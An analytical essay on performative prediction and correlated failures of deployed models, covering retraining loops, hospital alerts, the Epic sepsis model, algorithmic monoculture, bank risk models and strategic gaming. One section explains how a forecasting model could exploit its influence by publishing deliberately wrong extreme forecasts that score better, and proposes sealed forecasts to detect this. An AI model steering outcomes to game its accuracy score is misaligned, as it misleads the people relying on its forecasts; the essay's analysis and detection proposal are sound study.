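For example, suppose a navigation app publishes a predicted travel time for a road. A longer prediction leads some drivers to avoid the road, which makes it faster. Let the actual time in minutes be 60 − 0.5θ, where θ is the predicted time. If the app first predicts 60 and is then repeatedly retrained on the latest actual time, its predictions go to 30, 45 and 37.5, and eventually settle at 40. Now suppose drivers respond three times as strongly, so the actual time is 60 − 1.5θ. The stable prediction is 24 minutes, but an app that starts at 26 moves to 21, then 28.5, then about 17,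 then 34. On a real road the swings would eventually stop growing, because the travel time can't fall below that of an empty road, but the predictions still wouldn't settle.

The value of *a* depends partly on how many people use the app. If it is −1.5 when every driver uses the app and the effect is proportional to the number of users, it is −0.5 when a third of them do. The same program would then give stable predictions in a city with few users and unstable predictions in a city with many, so a successful trial with a few users would be weak evidence of how a wide rollout would go.

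The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped in the parameters, and the losses of neural networks usually aren't. The same model must always produce the same data, but nurses may gradually learn to ignore an alarm that is often false. The response to predictions must be gradual, but many medical systems respond only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

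### A stable model can be the worst one

In the navigation example, the stable prediction is also optimal, because the prediction changes only the average travel time, not how much travel times vary. In other cases, a prediction can also change how uncertain the outcome is.

Suppose a model gives every patient in a group the same chance of death, θ, and doctors give up sooner when θ is high, so that the actual chance of death is 0.1 + 0.8θ. A prediction of 50% is stable because it leads to 50% of patients dying. Repeated retraining converges to this prediction because the feedback strength, 0.8, is below 1. A model that starts by predicting 90% predicts 82% after one retraining, then 76%, and eventually approaches 50%.

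The stable prediction has an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest of any prediction between 0 and 1. If the model predicts certain death, 90% of patients die, and if it predicts certain survival, 10% die, so the expected squared error is only 0.10 in either case. Both predictions are optimal by the definition, but predicting death leads to nine times as many deaths. Performative risk measures only how well predictions match outcomes, so minimising it can favour a model that pushes patients towards a predictable outcome, good or bad.

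*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, even with a strongly convex loss. In the paper's example, this happens once ε exceeds γ/(2β), which is half the limit for convergence and also the boundary in the hospital example. But the paper also cites a result by Perdomo and colleagues that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. If a model has little influence on its data (small ε), retraining will therefore end up near the optimum.

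### How successful treatment can stop the alerts

A prediction is self-defeating when acting on it prevents the predicted outcome, and retraining a model on the resulting records can remove a useful alert. Suppose 40% of a certain type of patient die without treatment, and treatment halves the death rate. A hospital deploys a model that alerts doctors when the predicted risk of death is above 30%, and the doctors treat every patient with an alert. The model predicts 40% for these patients, so they all get treatment and 20% die. The developers then retrain the model on the new records, and it predicts a risk of 20%. This is below the threshold, so the alerts stop, the patients go untreated, and the death rate returns to 40%.

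| Period | Predicted risk | Alert | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | – | No | 400 |
| First model | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| Retrained model | 20% | No | 400 |
| Retrained again | 40% | Yes | 200 |

A hospital that keeps retraining its model averages 300 deaths per 1,000 patients, even though each model describes its training data correctly. If the hospital had kept the first model, it would have averaged 200, although that model's predictions appeared to be twice as high as they should have been.

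More retraining can't solve this, because no prediction comes true. If the prediction is above 30%, 20% of patients die; otherwise, 40% die. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one published prediction must come true if the outcome varies continuously with the prediction. That result doesn't apply here because the death rate jumps at the alert threshold.

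If doctors responded gradually to predicted risk, the prediction could stabilize, but not necessarily at a value that leads to good outcomes. Suppose doctors treat nobody at a predicted risk of 10%, everyone at 50%, and a steadily rising share in between. The death rate is then 0.45 − 0.5θ, where θ is the predicted risk, and repeated retraining settles on a prediction of 30%. The model is now perfectly accurate, but only half the patients get treatment and 300 per 1,000 die. A model that always predicted 50% would be badly wrong, but everyone would get treatment and 200 per 1,000 would die.

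The cycle depends on several assumptions. If doctors treat a share c of the patients with alerts, the death rate is 40% − 20% × c, so it stays above the threshold and the alerts stay on unless doctors treat at least half of these patients. Doctors may also keep treating them after the alerts stop because they have seen that treatment works. Keeping the old records in the training data is not enough to end the cycle. If the periods are equally long and the developers always train on all of them, the average risk alternates between exactly 30% and slightly more, so the alerts still switch on and off.

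The most important assumption is that the retrained model doesn't take treatment into account. To estimate a patient's risk without treatment, its developers could record who was treated and include that in the model. But if every patient of this type gets an alert and every alert leads to treatment, the new records include none who went untreated. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that when a deterministic model has generated all the predictions, even a complete record of them is not enough, in general, to separate their effect from that of the patients' characteristics.

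Developers can separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the patient's characteristics in three situations. First, if the predictions contain some randomness, similar patients receive different predictions, and developers can compare their outcomes. Second, if the predictions come in steps while the underlying risk varies smoothly, a jump in outcomes between nearly identical patients on either side of a step shows the prediction's effect. Third, the deployed model may be a more complicated function of the patient's characteristics than the real relationship between those characteristics and the outcome. In all three situations, the hospital must have saved the predictions when they were made. Deliberately withholding some predictions also works, but it may deprive clinicians of useful warnings.

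### Models trained under other models

A hospital may run dozens of models over the years, and a new one learns from patients whose treatment depended on the others. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate the cost in a simple case, where the outcome equals some function of the patient's characteristics plus α times the prediction that staff saw. Suppose developers train a model on records from a period when staff used one set of predictions, and test it when staff are using another. With squared error and an otherwise perfect fit, its expected loss rises by:

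α² × average squared difference between the two sets of predictions

If α is 0.5 and the two sets differ by 20 percentage points for every patient, the new model's risk estimates are off by 10 points, even if they were exactly right on the old records and the patients haven't changed.

Acting on predictions can also create a hidden dependence between models for different illnesses. Suppose a hospital has a model that warns of severe infection, and early treatment halves these patients' risk of kidney failure from 30% to 15%. A second model, which predicts kidney failure, is trained on data in which their risk is already 15%. If the infection model then goes offline, patients lose its warnings and their risk returns to 30%, but the kidney model still predicts 15%. Testing each model while the other is working would not reveal this dependence, which can exist even if the models come from different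 companies and use different methods.

In other cases, predictions determine which outcomes anyone records. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a lender who sees repayment outcomes only for applicants the model approved. Similarly, suppose a model reads scans containing 50 tumours and flags 40 of them, and the hospital biopsies only the flagged patients. The hospital's records will contain only the 40 confirmed tumours that the model flagged, so the model's miss rate will appear to be zero instead of 20%. Some of the missed tumours will turn up later as advanced cancers, but they will count as misses only if someone links those patients to the old scans. If developers train a successor on the biopsy results, it may also learn to treat the kind of tumour that the first model missed as healthy tissue.

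### Good predictive scores alongside worse outcomes

Hospitals often monitor a model's discrimination, its ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

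van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. They imagine a cancer centre that wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It uses tumour growth to predict who will live another six months, and treats only patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

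In a hypothetical example, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without. When everyone is treated, overall survival is 50% and the model's AUC is 0.60. If the model's predictions lead doctors to withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, overall survival falls to 40% and the AUC rises to 0.71. The AUC rises because withholding treatment widens the survival gap between the two groups.

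A model's score can also fall because the model helped patients. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 40% risk of death and the rest have a 10% risk, and at first nobody gets treatment. A model then leads doctors to treat the high-risk half, whose risk falls to 20%. Overall deaths fall from 25% to 15%, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A safety committee that withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would end a treatment programme that worked.

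The committee therefore learns nothing from whether AUC rose or fell unless it also knows how doctors treated patients before. The table summarises van Amsterdam and colleagues' results for an outcome such as death or survival.

| Treatment before the model | What changes with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | High-risk patients start treatment | Harm | Benefit |
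| Nobody | Low-risk patients start treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | High-risk patients stop treatment | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Low-risk patients stop treatment | Benefit | Harm |

These rules hold in a simplified setting. The model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic, doctors follow a fixed threshold, the mix of patients stays the same, and before deployment doctors treated either everyone or no one. In practice, doctors usually treat some patients and not others, and a new hospital wing can change the mix. Simulations of many combinations of risk and treatment effect within this setting produced harmful models even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations don't measure how often such harm occurs in hospitals.

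Calibration can also mislead. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of 40%, 40% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, then for each group of patients, either doctors give the same treatment as before or the change in treatment has no effect. In the alert example, the first model predicted that 40% would die, but its use saved lives and 20% died, so it was no longer calibrated.

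Losing calibration doesn't prove that a model helped patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived because using the model harmed them. When a model has many inputs, patients with the same score can also differ. If half of those with a predicted risk of 40% now have a 30% risk and the other half a 50% risk, the model remains calibrated even though it has helped some patients and harmed others.

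### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and fast treatment lowers the risk of death. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a learned model that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model identified 33% of the sepsis cases in that study, and 12% of its alerts were correct. A later meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76–0.83 Epic had reported from three sites.

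Part of the gap may come from how each side defined the onset and timing of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who took part in the 2021 study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used different definitions, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

An alert also adds little if a doctor has already started treatment. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores the model at three cut-off points, using records of 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. It counts orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

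| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged stays involved sepsis, about the same as the rate among all stays. Before doctors acted, then, using this model's alerts to find patients with sepsis was little or no better than picking patients at random.

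The likely reason is that the model was partly detecting the doctors' suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and in 85% of sepsis cases the first order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The doctors influenced the model rather than the reverse, so this isn't performative prediction in the strict sense, but it produces the same misleading agreement between predictions and records. It also makes the model a poor backup for the doctor, because if the score rises mainly after she orders antibiotics, the model will tend to miss the same patients she does.

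Two other things could explain the drop. Predictions made earlier in a stay draw on less information, so some decline is normal for any model. The alerts may also have worked, a possibility that van Amsterdam and colleagues raise about the 2021 study. If flagged patients would otherwise have had a 10% risk and early treatment halved it, 5% would develop sepsis, the rate Kamran and colleagues observed. That would be a very large effect, so prevention probably isn't the main explanation, but records of what happened after the alerts can't rule it out. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had published evidence that the model benefited patients in other clinical workflows.

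Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. Counting only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the new model's AUC slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Its correct sepsis predictions came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted, depending on the health system.

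The new model is clearly better by these measures, but most of its alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

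The new model's alerts were live during the study, so they may have influenced the outcomes that the researchers used to score it. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Suppose an alert leads a doctor to order both for a patient with failing organs who would otherwise have had neither. The patient then counts as a sepsis case that the model predicted correctly, but if the doctor had ignored the alert, it would have counted as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy.

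They give two reasons to think the effect was small. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the new model arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. These reasons are good but not conclusive, because the overall rate could stay the same while the alerts shifted doctors' attention from some patients to others. The old model also ran silently during the study, so any such effect would favour the new model in the comparison. Running both silently would have avoided this, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The study also wasn't designed to measure whether fewer patients died, the most important outcome for a warning system.

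### Similar models in a shared market

Different organisations' models can also affect each other's data if they act in the same environment. The best-known case involves quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose investments. Over a few days in August 2007, many funds that bought shares their models ranked highly and bet against those ranked poorly lost heavily, while the stock market as a whole moved much less.

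The usual explanation is that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. Other funds held many of the same shares because their models looked for similar patterns in similar data. The sales pushed down the prices of those shares, which caused losses at the other funds. Some of them then had to sell too, and prices fell further. Funds that had bet against a share had to buy it to close the bet, which pushed its price up and caused losses at other funds with the same bet. Funds keep their positions secret, so this explanation is largely inferred from price movements.

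Borrowing makes such a loop stronger. Suppose a fund holds shares worth $100 million, bought with $25 million of its own money and $75 million of loans. If prices fall by 1%, its shares are worth $99 million and its own money shrinks to $24 million. To keep its loans at three times its own money, it can hold only $96 million in shares, so it must sell $3 million worth. Selling is sensible for each fund, even if its original forecasts contained no errors.

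Suppose that each fund's response to a 1% fall lowers the price by a further 0.1%. With n similar funds, every fall causes another fall 0.1n times as large. The total fall is m/(1−a), the same formula as for repeated retraining, where m is the initial fall of 1% and a = 0.1n.

| Similar funds | a | Total fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | No limit in this model |

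Going from one fund to five adds less than 1 percentage point to the fall, while going from five to nine adds 8 points. In real markets, the fall eventually stops because low prices attract other buyers. But a fund that tested its strategy on prices from years when it had few imitators would have seen almost none of this risk. To estimate the risk, it would also have needed to know how many competitors held the same shares, which it couldn't learn from its own records.

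The funds of 2007 did not use modern learned models, and many relied on fairly simple statistical rules that people had designed. Their losses came at least as much from borrowing as from the forecasts. The episode is evidence that funds with similar strategies can harm each other through a shared market, not that neural networks will behave this way. A similar loop could arise on roads if several companies' cars all avoid a blocked freeway by taking the same side street. Even if every company's traffic model was accurate when its cars set off, the street could jam, depending on how many cars take it and how much spare capacity it has.

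## Incentives to converge, to game and to steer outcomes

In August 2007, the funds harmed each other by selling, even though each had a sensible reason to sell. Organisations that adopt learned models can face a similar problem, because the best choice for each one can be bad for the group.

### Why competitors choose the same model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest.

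Suppose one candidate is outstanding, two are ordinary, and the firms care only about hiring the outstanding one. The evaluators make mistakes independently, and the order of the two ordinary candidates is random.

| Ranking | Puts her first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own evaluator | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Shared algorithm | 66% | 20% | 14% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss her only when it ranks her last, which happens 14% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, whichever firm hires first misses her 40% of the time. When that happens, the other firm chooses between her and one ordinary candidate. It hires her if its evaluator ranked her first (60%) or ranked her second behind the candidate already hired (10%), so it misses her the remaining 30% of the time. Both firms therefore miss her 12% of the time (40% × 30%).

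The next table gives a firm's chance of hiring her, averaged over the two hiring orders.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 44% | 41.9% |
| The shared algorithm | 48.2% | 43% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms adopt it, each firm's chance of success falls from 44% to 43%, because sharing one ranking removes the second chance that two separate rankings give a candidate.

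Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the evaluators are, if two conditions hold. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but in one well-known model sharing a ranking makes no difference.

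The calculated losses are small. In one example with three candidates, the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires. In another, with three firms, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. A much more accurate algorithm improves hiring even if everyone uses it. In the invented example, this would happen if the algorithm ranked the outstanding candidate last less than 12% of the time.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that when any number of firms each make their own best choice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve. This guarantee requires every source of advice to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a source violates that condition badly enough, the loss has no limit. Safety engineers worry most about inputs that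 violate it, where a model is wrong more often than right.

### Which parts of the hiring models apply to safety

Peng and Garg (2023) argue in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that a shared algorithm can benefit applicants on average. In their model, the number of jobs is fixed, so firms hire the same number of people whether or not they share an algorithm. When they do share one, an applicant who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take her favourite, so fewer people than under separate evaluations end up at firms they like less.

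Employers, however, do worse with a shared evaluation. If there are many firms and extreme scoring errors are rare enough, firms that evaluate applicants separately select almost exclusively the best ones, even when each evaluation is very noisy. Strong applicants may also prefer separate evaluations, because they are then nearly certain to get some job.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 single-job firms. Among the markets that used language models, the one with a single shared model was worst for employers, but it gave hired applicants the jobs closest to their first choice. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

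A shared model reduces the value of a second medical opinion, just as it reduces the value of an extra job application. But when a firm wrongly rejects someone, another applicant gets the job, whereas missing one patient's tumour doesn't help anyone else. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that, because the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm need not exclude more people from work. The paper leaves medicine to later research, and accepts that sharing probably does exclude more people where one person can receive any number of favourable decisions, as with film awards.

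Suppose two hospitals use different models that each miss 10% of tumours, and both models miss the same 3%. A vendor offers both hospitals a model that misses 8%. A hospital that considers only its own miss rate should buy it. The risk of a missed tumour then falls from 10% to 8% for patients who visit one hospital, but rises from 3% to 8% for those who get a second opinion at the other. The shared model misses fewer tumours in total unless more than about 29% of patients get a second opinion. If nobody does, and each missed tumour does the same harm regardless of the others, there is no conflict and both hospitals should switch.

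Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining many algorithms into one that everyone uses. In their simulations of hiring, averaging all the firms' estimates worked better than having each firm use its own. A combined model could also reduce missed tumours, but a second hospital using it would still miss the ones the first missed.

They also expect competition to encourage variety, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates that others overlook. A hospital gains much less from finding tumours that its competitors would have missed, because patients rarely know which hospital would have caught theirs. Variety may also be harder to get if language models make the choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded being different, while people in the same games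 diverged.

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared algorithm can stop everyone from learning. Suppose there is a 20% chance that bad luck makes an algorithm abandon the better of two treatments. If every hospital follows that algorithm, there is a 20% chance that they all abandon the treatment and never learn that it was better. If five groups of hospitals learned separately and their luck was independent, the chance that all five abandoned it would be 0.03%. In practice, the groups would have read the same early trials, and some doctors would keep using the treatment anyway, so the real difference would be smaller.

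Developers have a similar reason to share data, because collecting more is expensive. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a shared dataset that happens to include no one from a small group, so every model trained on it may fail on that group. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing it. If five developers each collected their own 1,000, the chance that all five datasets missed the group would be 0.7%. A single shared dataset of 5,000 would have the same chance of missing it, so the protection comes from the additional data, which each developer would prefer others to pay for.

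### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners absorb losses before depositors do. International rules let banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and a bank with a lower estimate needs less capital. For example, if a new model cuts the requirement on €1 billion of loans from 6% to 5%, the bank can use €10 million of capital elsewhere.

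Germany introduced model-based bank regulation in stages. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used the staged introduction and records of individual loans to help separate the effect of the rules from changes in the economy. They found that banks systematically understated risk, and that banks with more to gain understated it more. Unintentional modelling errors would not obviously follow that pattern, although the banks with more to gain may also have differed in other ways.

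In an earlier working paper, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) estimate that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models predicted. An error of that size would mean that 1.5% to 2% of borrowers defaulted when a model predicted 1%. Loans made under the model-based rules defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, yet they required less capital. In a research brief on the study, Behn and colleagues conclude that the total credit risk of financial institutions rose, although the reform was meant to reduce it.

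A bank can understate risk without falsifying anything. Suppose its analysts build ten defensible models of a group of loans whose true default rate is 2%. The models' estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the bank always picks the lowest of the ten estimates, its figure will average about 1.5%, almost half a percentage point too low, even though each model would pass review by itself.

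Similarly, a developer that supplies its own safety evidence can choose which sites to test, what counts as a failure, which version to report and when to stop testing. Different definitions of sepsis, for example, may explain part of the gap between Epic's figures for its first sepsis model and those of outside studies, even if nobody intended to mislead. The German study measured banks, so its estimate does not show how large the bias would be for cars or hospital software.

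Regulators can also check a bank's estimates more easily than most safety claims. Ordinary defaults are common enough that regulators can see within a few years if a predicted rate was too low. A robotaxi company might claim that its whole fleet will fail together less than once in 1,000 years, but ten years without such a failure would be likely even if the true rate were once in 50 years.

The incentive also makes errors correlated. When ten banks all gain from lower risk estimates, their errors go in the same direction and the banking system ends up with too little capital. If their errors were independent, some banks would overestimate risk and others would underestimate it, so the system would have roughly the right amount.

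### People who change their score but not their risk

Researchers use the term strategic classification for situations in which people learn what a deployed model rewards and change their measured characteristics to get a better score. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of bank customers who change their payment patterns because a credit model uses those patterns. They also imagine a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success.

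Suppose a car insurer uses a phone app to score drivers from 0 to 100 on how smoothly they brake, and gives a $200 discount to anyone who scores at least 70. Drivers can raise their scores without becoming any safer by leaving the phone at home on difficult trips. If each extra point takes $10 worth of trouble, the discount outweighs the trouble for any driver who would otherwise score between 50 and 70.

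The insurer could respond by raising the threshold to 90. Only drivers with honest scores above 70 would then find it worth reaching, so the discount would go to the people it was meant for. But drivers with honest scores between 70 and 90 would have to game the app to get it, at an average cost of $100 each if their scores are evenly spread. The new threshold also fails if some drivers can raise their scores more cheaply. At $5 a point, a driver with an honest score just over 50 can profitably reach 90.

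Retraining can make the scores less useful. Many drivers who now score 70 would have scored between 50 and 70 had they not gamed the score, so as a group they have more accidents than drivers who scored 70 before. A model trained on the new records will give less weight to smooth braking, even though smooth braking is still a good sign in drivers who always carry the phone.

Some drivers raise their scores by keeping a longer distance from the car ahead, which makes them safer. The insurer can't tell this from gaming by the score alone, so it has to check whether drivers whose scores rose also had fewer accidents.

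Candidates gain more from gaming a model when many organisations use it, because one trick then works at all of them. Suppose a trick adds 10 points to a candidate's score from one algorithm and nothing to her score from any other, while real improvement adds 4 points to every score. If five firms share the algorithm, the trick helps her more than real improvement at all five. If each firm has its own, the trick works at only one, although Hedden and Raghavan point out that she might still concentrate on that firm. If all five firms instead use the average of five different algorithms' scores, the trick adds 2 points and real improvement adds 4.

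Kehrenberg and colleagues treat adversarial attacks, small changes to an input designed to change a model's output, as part of the same subject. A pattern that hides an obstacle from one robotaxi's model may hide it from every car in the fleet. The pattern would then be a common cause of failure, and an attacker could choose when and where to use it.

### Forecasters who gain from predictable outcomes

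A scoring rule is a formula for rewarding or penalising a forecaster once the outcome is known. Let q be the forecast probability of an event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A common rule sets the penalty at (q − y)². If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

In ordinary forecasting, q doesn't affect p, so the forecaster can reduce only the squared difference between q and p. Reporting q = p makes that difference zero, so an honest forecast is best. The other part, p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when p is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. If the forecast influences the event, the forecaster can also reduce this part by making the outcome more predictable.

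Suppose an agency publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and depositors withdraw their money when that probability is high. The bank's actual chance of failure is a base rate (10% for a sound bank, 40% for a weak one) plus half the published forecast.

| Bank | Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Sound | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
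| Weak | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Weak | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Forecasts of 20% for the sound bank and 80% for the weak bank are accurate once depositors have reacted to them, but the agency gets a lower penalty by publishing 0% and 100%, which it knows to be wrong. The false forecasts lower the sound bank's risk of failure from 20% to 10% and raise the weak bank's from 80% to 90%. Both earn the same score, as predicting certain death and certain survival did in the hospital example.

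The problem also arises when forecasts have less influence. If depositors reacted only a fifth as strongly, an accurate forecast for the sound bank would be about 11%. But the forecast with the lowest expected penalty would be about 6%, even though the actual chance of failure would still be close to 11%. A forecast has more influence when more people follow it, so wide adoption of one forecaster also makes exaggeration more rewarding.

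A human forecaster could work this out and act on it. Whether a learned model would do the same depends on how its developers train and select it. In ordinary supervised learning, they fit the model to existing records, and its future influence doesn't affect its score. In the bank example, repeatedly retraining a model on new records would lead to the accurate forecasts of 20% and 80%.

A company can unintentionally select a model that steers outcomes if it tries several versions in turn and keeps the one that was most accurate in use. For example, a version that always gave sound banks a 0% chance of failure would beat an accurate one. Training a model directly on its accuracy after deployment could have the same effect.

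An incentive to steer outcomes is not evidence that a system acts on it. Forecasts that are too close to 0% or 100% are weak evidence of steering, because many models are overconfident for other reasons. A better test would compare forecasts that people see with forecasts that stay sealed until the outcome is known. If the forecasts are well calibrated when sealed but too extreme when published, the model is probably exploiting its influence. The hospital studies described earlier did not make this comparison. Doctors' reactions can raise a model's AUC even if nobody has trained or selected the model to influence doctors.

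### The cost to other users

An organisation that adopts a widely used model affects the model's existing users. Suppose a shared fault stops all 1,000 devices that run a model, and repair crews can reach 50 of them in time. Each device has a 5% chance of being reached in time. If another 1,000 devices run the same model, a shared fault can stop twice as many devices, and each device's chance falls to 2.5%. New users may consider their own 2.5% chance, but they have no reason to consider the existing users' loss.

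If the total harm from a joint failure grows with the square of the number of users, each new user ignores almost half of the harm they add. Going from k users to k + 1 raises the total from k² to (k + 1)², an increase of 2k + 1 units. If all users share the harm equally, the new user bears k + 1 of these units and the existing users bear the other k.

Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, includes this cost in a model of farms that follow automated fertiliser advice. Each farm's error has a part that it shares with every other user of the same model and a part of its own. Across many farms, the separate parts nearly cancel out, while the shared part remains. When almost everyone uses the more accurate of two models, and their shared errors are independent of each other, moving some farms to the less accurate one reduces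 the total loss if:

λ > (r₂ − r₁)/(2ρr₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the expected squared errors of the more and less accurate models, and ρ is the shared part of that error. λ is the weight on damage from the farms' combined error, relative to each farm's own loss. If the less accurate model's squared error is 20% larger and a quarter of the error is shared, the threshold is 0.4. A farm that considers only its own loss will choose the more accurate model however large λ is.

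Belgaid applied this to published accuracy figures for five Moroccan cereal crops. Moving between 8% and 43% of farms to other models, depending on the crop, reduced the calculated loss by 11% to 42%. These results depend on illustrative values of 20 for λ and 0.25 for ρ, and on the assumption that the models' shared errors are independent of each other. When those errors had a correlation of 0.5, the reduction was only 1% to 16%, and at 0.95 or above it nearly disappeared. Using a less accurate model is therefore worthwhile only if its errors differ enough from those of the other models.

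Who bears the harm from a shared error also depends on who owns the devices. A robotaxi company with 1,000 cars loses fares on all of them if they block each other, so it has a reason to prevent that, but it has less reason to care about an ambulance stuck behind them. When 1,000 hospitals each buy the same model, none of them has a financial reason to consider how its choice affects the other 999.

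New users can also benefit the rest by encountering a fault first and reporting it, so that the vendor can correct the model for everyone. This helps most when a fault appears in a few places before it spreads. If a public holiday or a faulty update triggers the fault everywhere on the same day, there is no early warning and the additional users only make the failure larger.

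## How joint failure is estimated before and after deployment

Tests before release and records from daily use can both measure average failure rates well. Joint failures are harder to measure because they are rarer and show up only if the test or record includes whatever triggers them.

### What a test without failures shows

If a system's true failure probability is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the bound is about one failure in 1,000. A system that fails more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

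In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least that safe, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph (quoted by Brian Smith of NASA in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, 2018). By 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016). Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

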